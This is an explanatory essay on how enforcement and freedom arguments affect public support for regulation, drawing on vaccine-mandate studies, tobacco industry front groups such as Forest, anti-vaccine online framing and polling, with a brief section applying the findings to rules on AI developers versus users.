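### When enforcement loses willing people

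A government can get people to comply and still lose their goodwill. People who would have cooperated willingly can become less willing when a government or employer compels them, an effect economists call crowding out.

Betsch and Böhm (2016), in *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination*, tested whether making one vaccination compulsory reduces uptake of another that is voluntary. Participants played an online game in which two vaccination decisions affected their earnings. The first vaccination was compulsory for 144 players and voluntary for 153, while the second was voluntary for everybody. Compulsion made players with a rather negative view of vaccination angrier, which led to a 39 per cent fall in uptake of the second vaccine. The effect was concentrated among these players, and the study measured choices in a game rather than real vaccination decisions.

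Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, surveyed 4,799 Germans in the spring of 2020. She asked how far they would agree to take five precautions if the government strongly recommended them, and if it made them compulsory and checked compliance. The largest gap was over a contact-tracing app. The share who fully agreed to use it was 36 per cent when it was voluntary and 18 per cent when it was compulsory, while the share who did not agree at all rose from 22 to 41 per cent.

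The share of respondents who were less willing under enforcement ranged from 25 per cent for travel limits to 40 per cent for the app. The share who were more willing ranged from 12 per cent for the app to 28 per cent for masks, and roughly half were equally willing either way. For masks and travel limits, the gains and losses cancelled out. The survey measured attitudes, but its answers about the voluntary app closely matched later behaviour. Germans installed it on about 37 per cent of compatible phones within six weeks of its launch.

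People who distrusted the government reacted worse to enforcement, although the relationship was modest. People who trusted their fellow citizens also reacted worse, perhaps because they thought compulsion unnecessary or insulting. Older people who had grown up in communist East Germany minded enforcement less than older West Germans did, which suggests that living under control for a long time can make people more tolerant of it.

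*Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) reports three surveys of the same 2,018 Germans. Opposition to voluntary vaccination fell from 20.0 per cent in spring 2020 to 12.4 per cent a year later. Opposition to compulsory vaccination rose from 29.3 to 42.6 per cent, then fell to 31.6 per cent. About one person in six opposed compulsion in all three surveys, and three-quarters of that group had been willing to have the vaccine voluntarily at least once. A fourth survey in April 2022, two years into the pandemic, found no sign that exposure to COVID-19 rules had reduced aversion to compulsion.

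This counts against the idea that people simply get used to rules. But it doesn't refute Laurin and colleagues' theory, because the pandemic rules kept changing and, until late 2021, the German government had promised to keep vaccination voluntary. Respondents were mostly judging a mandate that might never come, and the theory predicts resistance in that situation.

The fourth survey also covered climate rules. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, found that enforcement reduced agreement by 52 per cent more for climate measures than for COVID-19 measures. For example, 43 per cent fully agreed to keep their living room at 21°C or below if this was voluntary, but only 15 per cent did if the government enforced it. The best predictor of aversion to enforcement was the belief that the rule "restricts my freedom", though people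 who dislike a rule may adopt that belief afterwards. People who thought a measure worked usually minded enforcement less, except for the limits on heating and meat, which restrict what people do at home and what they eat. Presenting the rules as protection against free-riders or as a shared moral duty made little difference.

A loss of willingness doesn't always reduce compliance. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (Albarracín et al., 2021) found across four American studies that requiring the vaccine for work, school or travel made people more likely to say they would get it, including people prone to reactance. In one of the studies, those people felt less morally obliged to get a required vaccine but still intended to. The review *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* likewise found that mandates raised total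 uptake, but also found signs that they can backfire where few people support them.

Researchers disagree about whether real mandates put people off other vaccines, as the one in Betsch and Böhm's game did. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards reported that American states with COVID-19 mandates had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that banned such requirements. In *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, Fitzgerald (2024) objected that they had adjusted for states' COVID-19 vaccination rates. If mandates raised those rates, a state that needed a mandate to reach the same rate as another probably had a more reluctant population already. Without the adjustment, states with mandates had higher uptake. But in *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors*, Brosi, Tung and colleagues (2026) found that first vaccinations increased where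 governors banned proof-of-vaccine requirements by executive order. Reactance could explain that, since the orders removed a threat to people's freedom to refuse.

### Rules on developers and rules on users

Requirements to test models before release and report incidents apply to a small number of companies. Few people train frontier models, so by Brehm's account these rules threaten no freedom that most people feel able to use. The nearest comparisons are the students who seldom drove and the Americans who read about a phone ban in India, and neither group reacted. Rules on developers should therefore provoke less public reactance than rules on users. The developers themselves are more like the frequent drivers, because the rules restrict something they do.

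This is an inference from research on other subjects, since none of these experiments involved AI. Researchers could test it fairly simply by asking some people about a testing rule for developers and others about an identity check for users, then comparing the two groups' anger and negative thoughts.

The same reasoning is less helpful to supporters of oversight once a rule becomes law. Students who seldom drove didn't rationalise the speed limit either when it was certain to take effect. If a rule on developers doesn't affect people's lives, they have no need to rationalise it, and support for it may not change.

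Limits on access affect what people can do more directly. Withdrawing a model people already use should provoke the most reactance, but people can also resent being refused something they have never had. *Reactance revisited* compared compulsory and scarce COVID-19 vaccines in experiments with 973 Germans and 1,394 Americans. Mandates provoked reactance in people who didn't want the vaccine, and scarcity provoked it in people who did. A developer that reserves a model for selected partners could likewise provoke reactance in people who want to use it, even if no law requires the restriction.

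Opponents can also make a rule on developers feel like a rule on users. A campaigner can describe pre-release testing as the government deciding which AI people may use, which makes a company's duty seem like a threat to the listener's own choices. People can also feel reactance on behalf of others, although Rosenberg and colleagues report that the bodily response is slower than when the threat is to themselves. Founders of small companies are more sympathetic victims than Anthropic or OpenAI, and Sacks's complaint about damage to the "startup ecosystem" presents startups as the victims.

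## Tobacco: a freedom argument paid for by industry

In April 1966 the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson produced a document headed "If you enjoy smoking…act now to protect your freedom to smoke". Congress had just required a health warning on every cigarette pack. TobaccoTactics' *Countering Industry Arguments Against Plain Packaging* cites the document as evidence that the industry developed the freedom argument as a tactic. TobaccoTactics is a University of Bath website that monitors tobacco companies and is openly critical of them. The document shows that a company was using the argument by 1966, but not that the industry invented it. Since at least Mill, liberals had objected to restricting people for their own good.

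The freedom argument suited the companies because it didn't depend on winning the medical dispute. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but a smoker who believed this could still resent being told what to do. In expectancy-value terms, the companies could get people to give more weight to freedom without changing their view of the health risk. The companies also kept disputing the science for decades.

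The companies' reputation was an obstacle. In 1978 the public relations firm Edelman advised R.J. Reynolds to ally itself with groups that warned of "governmental encroachments in personal choices and lifestyles". The freedom argument could reach people who, as Michael Prideaux of British American Tobacco later put it, "wouldn't normally take notice of what the tobacco industry say". Druckman found that frames need a credible source, which suggests that the advice was sensible.

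### Smokers' rights groups and other fronts

A front group appears independent or grassroots, but an interested party funds or directs it. For *We Will Speak as the Smoker* (2007), Elizabeth Smith and Ruth Malone studied about 1,100 internal industry documents on smokers' rights groups, one kind of front group. They found that tobacco companies had created or planned these groups in at least 26 countries since the late 1970s. The companies wanted them to keep the dispute over second-hand smoke alive, counter public health lobbyists and turn attention from the industry to smokers.

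Few smokers joined the rights groups. Smith and Malone saw a conflict between the groups' need for smokers who felt persecuted and wanted to organise and the companies' own advertising, which had long presented smokers as confident people who needed nobody's help. Many smokers also supported the restrictions, including nearly 40 per cent of Irish smokers before Ireland banned smoking in pubs. In Australia, the founders of a Tobacco and Alcohol Party promised in 2011 to be a "voice for choice". Its Facebook page had 31 members that August, according to Tobacco in Australia, a reference work published by the charity Cancer Council Victoria.

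Industry money was more effective in campaigns that needed votes rather than members. In *Tobacco War* (2000), Stanton Glantz and Edith Balbach describe two California ballot measures that would have restricted smoking in public places. Tobacco companies financed the opposition, which called itself Californians for Common Sense in 1978 and Californians Against Regulatory Excess in 1980. Neither name mentioned tobacco. Voters rejected the first measure by about 54 to 46 per cent and the second by about 53 to 47 per cent. These results don't show how much the freedom argument contributed, because the companies also warned about cost and far outspent the measures' supporters.

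In 1994, R.J. Reynolds set up Get Government Off Our Back, a group whose stated goals had no obvious connection with tobacco. Politicians tend to discount groups with a clear interest in the outcome, and a general campaign against regulation looked more like public opinion. Tobacco companies also funded Citizens for a Sound Economy, the predecessor of two organisations that later supported the Tea Party, an American conservative movement in which some of the same people and messages reappeared. That is evidence of how an industry can sustain a political network, but it doesn't show that ordinary Tea Party supporters were insincere about small government.

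### Forest and the "nanny state"

The British smokers' rights group Forest, founded in 1979, takes its name from the Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco. TobaccoTactics' *Forest* documents the group's funding. Forest's director, Simon Clark, told a parliamentary committee in 2000 that the tobacco industry provided 96 per cent of its £250,000 budget. The group's income was £175,000 in 2010, when the government said it would consider plain packaging for cigarettes. Income rose to £237,000 in 2011 and £346,000 in 2012, the year of the public consultation. About £330,000 of the 2012 total came from tobacco companies.

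Forest doesn't clearly meet the definition of a front group, because it admits who funds it. It named the companies on its website until February 2024, and afterwards disclosed only that UK-based tobacco companies donate most of its money. Some of its campaigning was less open. In 2011 the television chef Antony Worrall Thompson, a patron of Forest, submitted a petition against the smoking ban to the government's website at Clark's request. It carried his name and didn't mention Forest.

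People who call the state a nanny mean it is overprotective or interferes too much in personal choices. The label implies that the state treats adults like children, so even a non-smoker may feel insulted by a rule about cigarettes. Clark called plain packaging "another step towards the infantilisation of Britain", which made a rule on companies sound like a rule on their customers. The measure restricted what companies could print on a box, and adults would still be free to buy the same cigarettes.

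The industry and its allies often added a slippery-slope argument. In 1972 the chairman of Rothmans in Australia asked whether butter and milk would need danger labels too. Forty years later, Forest's campaign Hands Off Our Packs claimed that fizzy drinks, fatty foods and alcohol would be next for plain packaging. This prediction isn't absurd, since some public health advocates do want stricter rules on food and alcohol. TobaccoTactics replies that tobacco is a special case because it kills half of its lifelong users when used as directed. That is a good reason to treat tobacco differently, but it doesn't guarantee that future governments will.

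Forest also made factual claims that could be checked. In 2014 it advertised that smoking among Australian teenagers had risen by 36 per cent since 2010, before plain packaging began. In the survey behind that figure, the rate rose from 2.5 to 3.4 per cent, but the agency that ran it had already said the sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

### Newspapers and the language of public health

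*The Power of a Frame* (1998), by Lori Menashe and Michael Siegel, analysed front-page coverage of tobacco in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1985 to 1996 and identified roughly ten frames each for the industry and for tobacco control advocates. The industry kept returning to a few American values, such as personal freedom and free enterprise, while the advocates changed their main message more often. Menashe and Siegel thought the advocates needed a more consistent message.

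But smoke-free laws spread across the United States during the same years, so the industry did not win the argument by keeping its message consistent. Front-page coverage also doesn't measure what readers believed. Advocates who changed their message may have found stronger arguments, and in Chong and Druckman's experiments, the strength of an argument mattered more than repetition.

Fox argued in 2005, in *Framing tobacco control efforts within an ethical context*, that public health campaigners may also have strengthened the industry's frame. Companies were presenting themselves as protectors of individual rights and their opponents as fanatics. In 1986, R.J. Reynolds had a "Partisan Project" to counter "anti-smoking extremists". Campaigners spoke of a "war" on tobacco and compared the industry to a disease-carrying flea or tick. C. Everett Koop, a former Surgeon General, said in 2003 that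 an industry that had thrown so many punches below the belt had no right to ask for the Queensberry rules of boxing. Fox worried that listeners would conclude that campaigners felt entitled to break the rules too.

Fox recommended that campaigners present their work as protecting people and show respect for everyone's autonomy, including smokers'. Fox also advised them to be open about their own ties, since some worked closely with pharmaceutical companies while refusing any contact with tobacco firms. This is sensible advice for answering the charge that the controller is unfit, but Fox offered no evidence that the war metaphors had changed anyone's opinion, and said that the public had not necessarily accepted the industry's portrayal.

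### What weakened the argument

Evidence about second-hand smoke did the most to undermine the freedom argument on its own terms, because Mill's principle doesn't protect conduct that harms others. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. A waiter in a smoky bar had not chosen the risk as a smoker had, and might have to give up his job to avoid it. Many successful campaigns for smoke-free laws therefore spoke of workers' rights, which let them appeal to workers' freedom instead of asking people to care less about freedom.

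Tobacco companies' own documents undermined the older argument that smoking was a matter of self-control and free choice by showing that the companies had known for decades that nicotine was addictive. *Four Types of Killjoy*, a critique of anti-smoking campaigners from the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a British free-market think tank, concedes this. The IEA objects to the taxes and other measures that campaigners then justified by citing addiction, so it had little reason to exaggerate how much the documents helped the campaigners.

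Campaigners based a method called industry denormalisation on such revelations. It presents tobacco companies' conduct as unacceptable instead of blaming smokers. The best-known example is "truth", an American advertising campaign that told teenagers how cigarette companies had manipulated and deceived people. It began in Florida in 1998 and became national two years later. Researchers who evaluated the national campaign credited it with about 22 per cent of the fall in youth smoking during its early years.

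A review of 60 articles published by the end of 2010 concluded that industry denormalisation reduces smoking among young people and makes smokers more likely to intend to quit. But most of the studies surveyed people without following the same individuals over time, so people who already disliked smoking may have remembered the advertisements better. The foundation behind the national campaign also funded 12 of the studies of it. Three randomised trials found that advertisements about industry manipulation did not reduce teenagers' intentions to smoke. However, the teenagers saw far fewer advertisements than they would have in a real campaign, and in one trial only 34 per cent correctly identified what the advertisements were about.

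The effect of exposing a company also seems to depend on what people expect of companies. In one Russian survey, three-quarters of adults thought that tobacco firms definitely or possibly bribed politicians, but only a minority considered the firms unethical. Respondents apparently regarded bribery as normal business.

Most of this research measured smoking rather than support for laws. A study of 102,831 American adults in 2001 and 2002 did measure support, comparing areas where states had broadcast more or fewer anti-smoking advertisements. Support for a comprehensive ban on indoor smoking was about 2 percentage points higher with an average number of advertisements than with none. The association was similar in size for advertisements about the industry's conduct and for those about harm to other people. Neither kind was clearly linked to greater support for banning tobacco advertising.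 The study accounted for differences in age, income and state policy, but states that paid for many advertisements may have differed in other ways.

These effects are small, in line with what political campaigns usually achieve. They also qualify Fox's warning, because campaigns can attack an industry without losing public support when they have documents as evidence, rather than just a metaphor about fleas.

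### Ireland before and after its ban

Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs and restaurants, in March 2004. Researchers interviewed 769 adult Irish smokers by telephone in the weeks around New Year 2004, before the ban, and followed them up a year later. They asked whether people smoked in each kind of place and whether the smokers supported a total ban there.

| Place | Smoking reported before | Smoking reported after | Support for a total ban before | Support for a total ban after |
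|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 62% | 14% | 43% | 67% |
| Restaurants | 85% | 3% | 45% | 77% |
| Pubs and bars | 98% | 5% | 13% | 46% |

Support for the ban in pubs, where it had looked least popular, more than tripled but remained just short of a majority. Yet 83 per cent of the smokers called the law as a whole a good or very good thing, so many of them evidently approved of the law even though they would not have chosen its total ban in pubs.

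Enforcement was light, and the authorities had to prosecute only 11 of about 7,000 bars. They received 2,555 calls to a compliance line in the first six months, with monthly calls falling from 1,524 in the first month to 145 in September. Sixty-seven per cent of the public had supported the proposal before it became law.

Smokers may have changed their minds because they rationalised a rule they could no longer stop, as Laurin's theory predicts, or because pubs became more pleasant and the predicted disaster didn't happen. Surveys taken before and after the ban can't separate these explanations. Support also doesn't always rise this much. The American study of anti-smoking advertisements found no evidence that existing bans increased support for more comprehensive ones, perhaps because its three surveys covered only nine months.

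Experience may build less public support for AI oversight than it did for smoking bans. Everybody in an Irish pub could see and smell the difference the ban made, but the public won't notice when a developer tests a model and fixes a dangerous fault before release.

### New Zealand's repeal and Britain's new law

In December 2022, New Zealand's parliament passed a law to create a smoke-free generation, which went further than any smoke-free law. It would have permanently banned shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, cut the number of tobacco retailers from about 6,000 to 600, and removed nearly all the nicotine from cigarettes. A new coalition government repealed these measures in February 2024, before any had taken effect.

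Ministers mainly argued that the law would create a black market and concentrate crime around the remaining shops, and the finance minister acknowledged that tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. ACT, a coalition party that campaigns for personal freedom, had opposed the law in 2022. The repeal therefore doesn't show that the freedom argument had won voters over, only that a new government can repeal a law despite decades of evidence about tobacco. New Zealanders, unlike the Irish, never had the chance to get used to their law.

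The United Kingdom took up the idea as New Zealand was abandoning it. Its Tobacco and Vapes Bill, introduced in November 2024, included a lifelong ban on selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. TobaccoTactics reports that the bill became law in 2026. The oldest people in that group turn 18 in January 2027, so the ban on sales to adults is still untested.

Forest opposed the ban throughout and commissioned surveys to show that the public had doubts. The first, in December 2023, found that 58 per cent agreed that someone who can vote, drive, buy alcohol or hold a credit card at 18 should also be allowed to buy tobacco. That wording reminds people of adult rights just before they answer, like the free speech version of Sniderman and Theriault's rally question. Forest later claimed that 58 per cent supported alternatives to the generational ban, but that figure combined people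 who wanted to raise the age of sale to 21 with people who wanted to leave it at 18.

In February 2026 Forest urged members of the House of Lords to oppose the generational ban and raise the age to 21 instead. It had earlier insisted that adults "MUST be allowed to make an informed choice". Raising the age would deny 18-year-olds that choice for three years. Forest may have accepted a lesser restriction to avoid a permanent ban, as lobbyists often do, but its proposal is hard to reconcile with its stated principle.

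### Competent adults who choose to smoke

None of this settles whether a government should stop a competent adult from smoking. The libertarian magazine Reason argues against interference without relying on doubts about the health risks. It argues that people choose to smoke, and that smoking, unlike cholera, doesn't pass to others against their will. If a government may discourage any private decision that could lead to illness or injury, Reason argues, there is "no end to the interventions that could be justified". In a longer version of the argument, Reason calls public health "little more than a fig leaf for paternalism". A person can accept every medical finding about tobacco and still believe that an informed adult smoking alone at home wrongs nobody.

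American courts have not treated smoking as a constitutional right. ASH, an American anti-smoking group, cites a 2012 case in which a federal appeals court upheld a local smoking restriction in Missouri and declined to call smoking a fundamental right. The ruling concerns the legal power to restrict smoking, which a government can have without a good moral reason to use it.

Critics of this argument usually question how free the choice to smoke is. Most habitual smokers start before adulthood, when many underestimate how hard it will be to quit, and nicotine then makes it difficult to act on a change of mind. Tobacco companies have also spent heavily on persuading people to start. Tobacco in Australia argues that people's choices depend on their surroundings, and that the state can help create surroundings in which people are better able to choose for themselves.

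This reply is persuasive about many smokers, but not all. Some people start as adults, know the risks and don't want to quit. Addiction can also justify help with quitting or a limit on nicotine without justifying a ban on sale. And if marketing were enough to make a choice unfree, governments could overrule many ordinary purchases.

The strength of the liberty argument depends on the measure. It is weakest against workplace smoking bans, because other people breathe the smoke, and weak against plain packaging, which removes advertising from the pack but leaves the product on sale. It is strongest against a generational ban. Under the British rule, a person born on 31 December 2008 could legally buy cigarettes at 40, and a person born the next day could not. Supporters reply that the ban takes nothing from existing adult smokers and may stop many people from becoming addicted before they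 are old enough to judge the risk. Someone who accepts that reply still has to explain why the ban should apply to those people when they are middle-aged.

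## Vaccines: from claims about safety to claims about rights

Campaigners opposed compulsory vaccination in the name of liberty long before cigarette companies spoke of the freedom to smoke. Anti-vaccination leagues formed in Victorian England, and the Massachusetts Anti-Compulsory Vaccination League paid for the most famous American court case on the subject. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made vaccination compulsory during a smallpox outbreak in 1902, and a minister named Henning Jacobson refused to be vaccinated or to pay the $5 fine. His lawyers argued that his right to decide about his own body outweighed the state's power to require vaccination. The US Supreme Court ruled against him in 1905.

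Jacobson's own reason for refusing vaccination was more practical. He and his son had reacted badly to earlier vaccinations, as the historians Caitjan Gainty and Agnes Arnold-Forster recount in *Vaccines are being portrayed as limiting personal freedom*, published by Gavi. Smallpox vaccines often had side effects at the time, and the squads that vaccinated people in Massachusetts lodging houses brought policemen to hold them down. Gainty and Arnold-Forster argue that the anti-vaccination leagues' talk of liberty hid reasonable complaints about safety and class prejudice.

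So people sometimes make the freedom argument even when the facts aren't against them. But by the early 21st century, the evidence contradicted vaccine opponents' best-known claim, that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism.

### The turn on Facebook

In *Facebook Pages, the "Disneyland" Measles Outbreak, and Promotion of Vaccine Refusal*, Broniatowski and colleagues (2020) measured how vaccine opponents' arguments changed, using more than 250,000 posts from 204 Facebook pages that opposed vaccines between October 2009 and October 2019. The share of posts about safety fell over the decade (its correlation with time was −0.61), while the share about civil liberties rose less steadily (0.33). Different kinds of page also became more alike. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of the study, published under the same title, 90 pages mainly promoted refusal as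 a civil liberty and 90 concerned safety and effectiveness, with some pages in more than one category.

The researchers identified three turning points:

- In January 2015, a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California drew national attention to people who refused vaccines. Posts about civil liberties and "totalitarianism" increased.
- In April 2016, the film *Vaxxed* came out, directed by the discredited former doctor Andrew Wakefield. Civil liberties pages posted more, but much of the increase promoted the film, and the share of posts about liberty fell for a time.
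- In January 2019, during further measles outbreaks, activity jumped on pages named after US states, such as "Michigan for Vaccine Choice". They urged followers to attend rallies and to vote for or against particular bills.

David Broniatowski said in George Washington University's *Vaccine Opposition Online Uniting Around ‘Civil Liberties’ Argument* (2020) that calling refusal a civil right lets vaccine opponents "sidestep the science". It also lets them appeal to people who vaccinate their own children but dislike compulsion. *Stressing freedom, vaccine opponents rebranding in virus era* (Dupuy, 2020) gives an example from that year's election campaign. Kamala Harris had said she would take a COVID-19 vaccine if health professionals recommended it, but not on Donald Trump's word. Medical freedom accounts responded by asking people to imagine a mandate from a leader they disagreed with.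 A Democrat could worry about such a mandate without believing anything false about vaccines.

The Facebook study counted what opponents posted and didn't measure what readers believed before or after seeing it, so it can't show that the new argument persuaded anyone. The trend also doesn't prove that opponents deliberately changed strategy, because people post more about mandates when legislators are debating them, as they were in 2015 and 2019.

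In California, posts about civil liberties first surged just before opponents of vaccine mandates lost a legislative fight. After the Disneyland outbreak, State Senator Richard Pan proposed ending the "personal belief" exemption that let parents refuse school vaccines. Renée DiResta, who helped found a group supporting the bill, recalls in *A Decade After Disneyland* that the bill polled well, although the anger on social media gave the opposite impression. The bill became law in June 2015. Attwell and Hannah report in *Convergence on Coercion* that DiResta had earlier asked local politicians to act on exemptions and found "no momentum for change". The outbreak seems to have affected California's politics more than the online campaign did.

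### What opponents say in public

In a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign study, the sociologist Tim Liao sorted 150 slogans from news photographs of protests against federal COVID-19 vaccine mandates between November 2021 and January 2022. He classed 46 per cent of the slogans as assertions of individual rights, such as "my body, my choice", and 44 per cent as resistance to government control, such as "stop the mandate". The remaining 10 per cent contained misinformation or other anti-science claims.

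These figures probably understate how many protesters believed false claims about vaccines. A placard has room for only a few words, and people protesting a mandate are likely to use them to object to the mandate. News photographers and editors also chose which placards to show. Liao pointed out that people who believe disinformation are more likely to resist a mandate and assert their rights.

*Personal rights over public Health* (Matthews, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2024) analysed 102 statements that 84 opponents of vaccines or vaccine requirements made at five hearings in the Texas legislature in 2021. Safety and effectiveness came up in 76 statements, medical freedom in 65 and discrimination against unvaccinated people in 42. Many witnesses evidently made both kinds of argument, so opponents had added claims about rights without giving up claims about safety.

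Witnesses raised medical freedom in about seven in ten statements at the three hearings on mandates, but in only about a quarter at the two hearings on vaccine information and consent. At the longest hearing, they talked mostly about the COVID-19 vaccine, but the bill being considered would in effect have ended every vaccine requirement in Texas, including those for schools. Many people's objections to a new vaccine could therefore have helped end requirements for older ones.

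The witnesses weren't typical Texans. The four who spoke most often, at four or five hearings each, all belonged to the campaign group Texans for Vaccine Choice. The researchers weren't neutral, since one of them, Lakshmanan, works for The Immunization Partnership, which promotes vaccination.

A national poll gives a better idea of what ordinary opponents think. CIDRAP's *4 in 5 Americans support childhood vaccine requirements, poll finds* reports a March 2025 survey in which 21 per cent of adults opposed vaccine requirements for schools. Of these opponents, 79 per cent gave parental choice as a major reason, and only 40 per cent gave concern about safety. Many also believed versions of the capture charge. Sixty-six per cent thought that politics and big companies had too much influence on the agencies enforcing the requirements, and 54 per cent thought that the requirements enriched vaccine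 makers.

### Support for school requirements

Most Americans still think schools should require vaccines, but polls disagree about how far support has fallen. The newest party figures come from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026), a survey conducted in March and April 2026. The clearest evidence of a fall comes from the Pew Research Center, whose series Yam, Kikuchi and Pula (2025) report in *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?*

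| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2016 | 82% | 83% | 79% |
| Pew, October 2019 | 82% | 86% | 79% |
| Pew, March 2023 | 70% | 85% | 57% |
| Pew, October 2025 | 69% | 86% | 52% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, March 2025 | 79% | 90% | 68% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, March–April 2026 | 77% | 91% | 65% |

The Harvard series has stayed between 74 and 79 per cent since 2021. It began after the pandemic did, so it would have missed any earlier fall. The questions also differ. Pew asks only about the MMR vaccine, and its alternative to a requirement is that parents should be able to decide, even if that may create health risks for others. Harvard's alternative is that parents should be able to send unvaccinated children to school. Pew's mention of parents deciding may reduce support for a requirement, but its mention of risks to others may increase it, so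 the wording doesn't obviously explain why Republican support is lower in Pew's surveys.

Other polls don't show a clear recent trend. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that support for an MMR requirement rose from 63 per cent in 2023 to more than 70 per cent in January 2025, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025). Pew's figure barely moved between 2023 and 2025. Gallup found only about half in favour of a government requirement in 2024, according to the Associated Press's *What polls show about Americans' views on childhood vaccine mandates*. Reuters' *Poll* (2026) found in February 2026 that 74 per cent thought the government should require healthy children to be vaccinated to attend school.

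Parents seem somewhat less supportive of school vaccine requirements than adults in general. In the Harvard survey of March 2025, 72 per cent of parents and guardians supported them, against 79 per cent of all adults, as CIDRAP reported. KFF's *Most Parents Nationally and in Florida Want Schools to Require Vaccines* (2025) describes another survey from that year, in which 81 per cent of parents, and three-quarters of Republican parents, supported requiring measles and polio vaccines. But that question allowed for some medical or religious exceptions, which makes a requirement easier to accept.

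### Laws that moved further than opinion

Some states have loosened their rules even though most people support school requirements. In Texas, parents who object to vaccines for "reasons of conscience" can get an exemption, but for years they had to write to the state for a form. In 2017, Texans for Vaccine Choice backed a bill to let parents print the form from a website. The Texas Observer's *How the Texas Legislature Reached a Dangerous Stalemate on Vaccines* reports that the bill died in committee. The state adopted much the same change in 2025.

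The group also won a victory in 2017, when legislators voted 74 to 58 to leave vaccinations out of medical checks for children entering state care. One supporter called it an "issue of liberty", and a similar provision became law. The state went further in 2023 with a law that bars private employers from requiring COVID-19 vaccination and sets a $50,000 fine, The Texas Tribune reported.

Before and during the 2025 session, legislators filed more than 20 bills that Texans for Vaccine Choice supported, according to The Texas Tribune's *Several bills filed to weaken vaccine mandates* (2025). Rebecca Hardy, who leads the group, said it was "not anti-vaccine". Some bills to loosen the rules failed, including one that would have penalised providers for giving a COVID-19 vaccine without informed consent (The Immunization Partnership, 2025).

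In 2025, Idaho passed the Medical Freedom Act, which bars businesses and public bodies from requiring vaccines in most circumstances. That September, Florida's surgeon general announced that the state would end all its vaccine mandates, including those for schools. In November, Pew still described the school changes as a plan.

A small group can win such laws if its members care much more than everyone else. Jason Sabo, a pro-vaccine lobbyist in Texas, told the Observer that few people vote in primary elections, so vaccine opponents could form a powerful bloc with a few other committed groups. The freedom argument may have helped by giving vaccine opponents something in common with gun-rights campaigners and opponents of big government. That would have given the movement more political influence without changing the average voter's mind.

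### Party, pandemic and trust

Posts making civil liberties arguments had been increasing for years before Republican support fell. Pew found 79 per cent of Republicans in favour of an MMR requirement in both 2016 and 2019, then 57 per cent in 2023. If these arguments alone had been enough to lower support, some of the decline should have appeared before the pandemic.

COVID-19 brought vaccine mandates that applied to adults and threatened some people's jobs, so mandates no longer mainly affected parents of schoolchildren. The pandemic also made vaccination a partisan issue. Ashley Kirzinger of KFF, a health research organisation, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC Poll* (2025) that party identity generally drives feelings about vaccines, not the reverse. She thought the partisan divide over COVID-19 vaccines was now affecting views of other vaccines. Pew's figures are consistent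 with this because Democratic support hardly changed, although Democrats lived through the same pandemic and could see the same arguments online.

The mandates may also have provoked resistance directly, as compulsion did in Betsch and Böhm's vaccination game and Schmelz's German surveys. But Republicans who resented the COVID-19 mandates were also hearing Republican politicians attack the mandates, so national polls can't separate the effect of the mandates from the effect of the politicians' attacks.

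Falling trust in health agencies does not fully explain changes in support for school vaccine requirements. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Democrats who trusted the health recommendations of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) fell from 92 to 34 per cent, but their support for the requirements stayed at about 90 per cent. Republicans' trust rose slightly, from 63 to 67 per cent, with no matching rise in support for the requirements.

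Trust may still matter. Under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, the government had dropped several childhood vaccine recommendations. Democrats who disliked that had no reason to turn against vaccines. Republicans who lost trust during the pandemic distrusted agencies that were promoting vaccines, so their distrust could have extended to the vaccines. Still, a person can evidently support a rule while distrusting the national agency most closely associated with it.

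Republicans' beliefs about the MMR vaccine also changed, but less than their support for requiring it. The share who said its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 91 per cent in 2016 to 78 per cent in 2025, while support for the requirement fell by 27 points, about twice as much. By 2025, at least a quarter of Republicans thought the vaccine was worth having but didn't want schools to require it. In expectancy-value terms, this is consistent with people giving more weight to freedom, which could be because of the argument, the mandates or party loyalty. All three probably contributed, but the surveys described here can't be used to work out how much each did.

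### Freedom as a reason to have the vaccine

In *COVID-19 Vaccine Framing and Acceptance Among Adults Who Are Vaccine Hesitant*, Krishnamurthy and Hu (2026) used random assignment to isolate the effect of a freedom frame that favoured vaccination. In May 2024 they showed 907 American adults 12 pairs of imaginary COVID-19 vaccines. For each pair, participants could choose either vaccine or refuse both. The vaccines varied in how well they prevented infection and severe disease, how often they caused minor and major side effects, and how long protection lasted. Each also came with one of three reasons to take it: to comply with government recommendations, to help prevent the spread of disease, or "personal freedom to do what you want to do".

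Krishnamurthy and Hu then divided participants at the median score on a questionnaire about vaccine concerns. For the more concerned half, they estimated that the freedom reason would raise acceptance of the best vaccine by 6.3 percentage points compared with the government reason (95 per cent credible interval 2.9 to 11.5). They found no such difference among the less concerned half.

The effect depended heavily on the vaccine. It was 15.1 points for one with a mix of good and bad features and only 0.1 for the worst. Most people will choose a good vaccine whatever reason they hear, and almost nobody will choose a bad one, so a frame can have the most effect when the choice is close. If forced to choose between two otherwise identical vaccines, about two-thirds of the more concerned group would have picked the one with the freedom reason. Across all participants, though, the reason accounted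 for only about 3 per cent of the importance given to the vaccines' features, compared with 33 per cent for preventing infection.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the freedom frame. Jess Steier, a public health specialist, argued in CIDRAP's *Describing vaccines in terms of freedom can lead some hesitant older adults* that the word "comply" could itself provoke reactance. Part of the 6.3 points may therefore come from a badly worded government message that lowered acceptance. Giving preventing spread as the reason also raised acceptance compared with the government reason, whether or not people had concerns, but among the more concerned it raised acceptance less than the freedom reason did.

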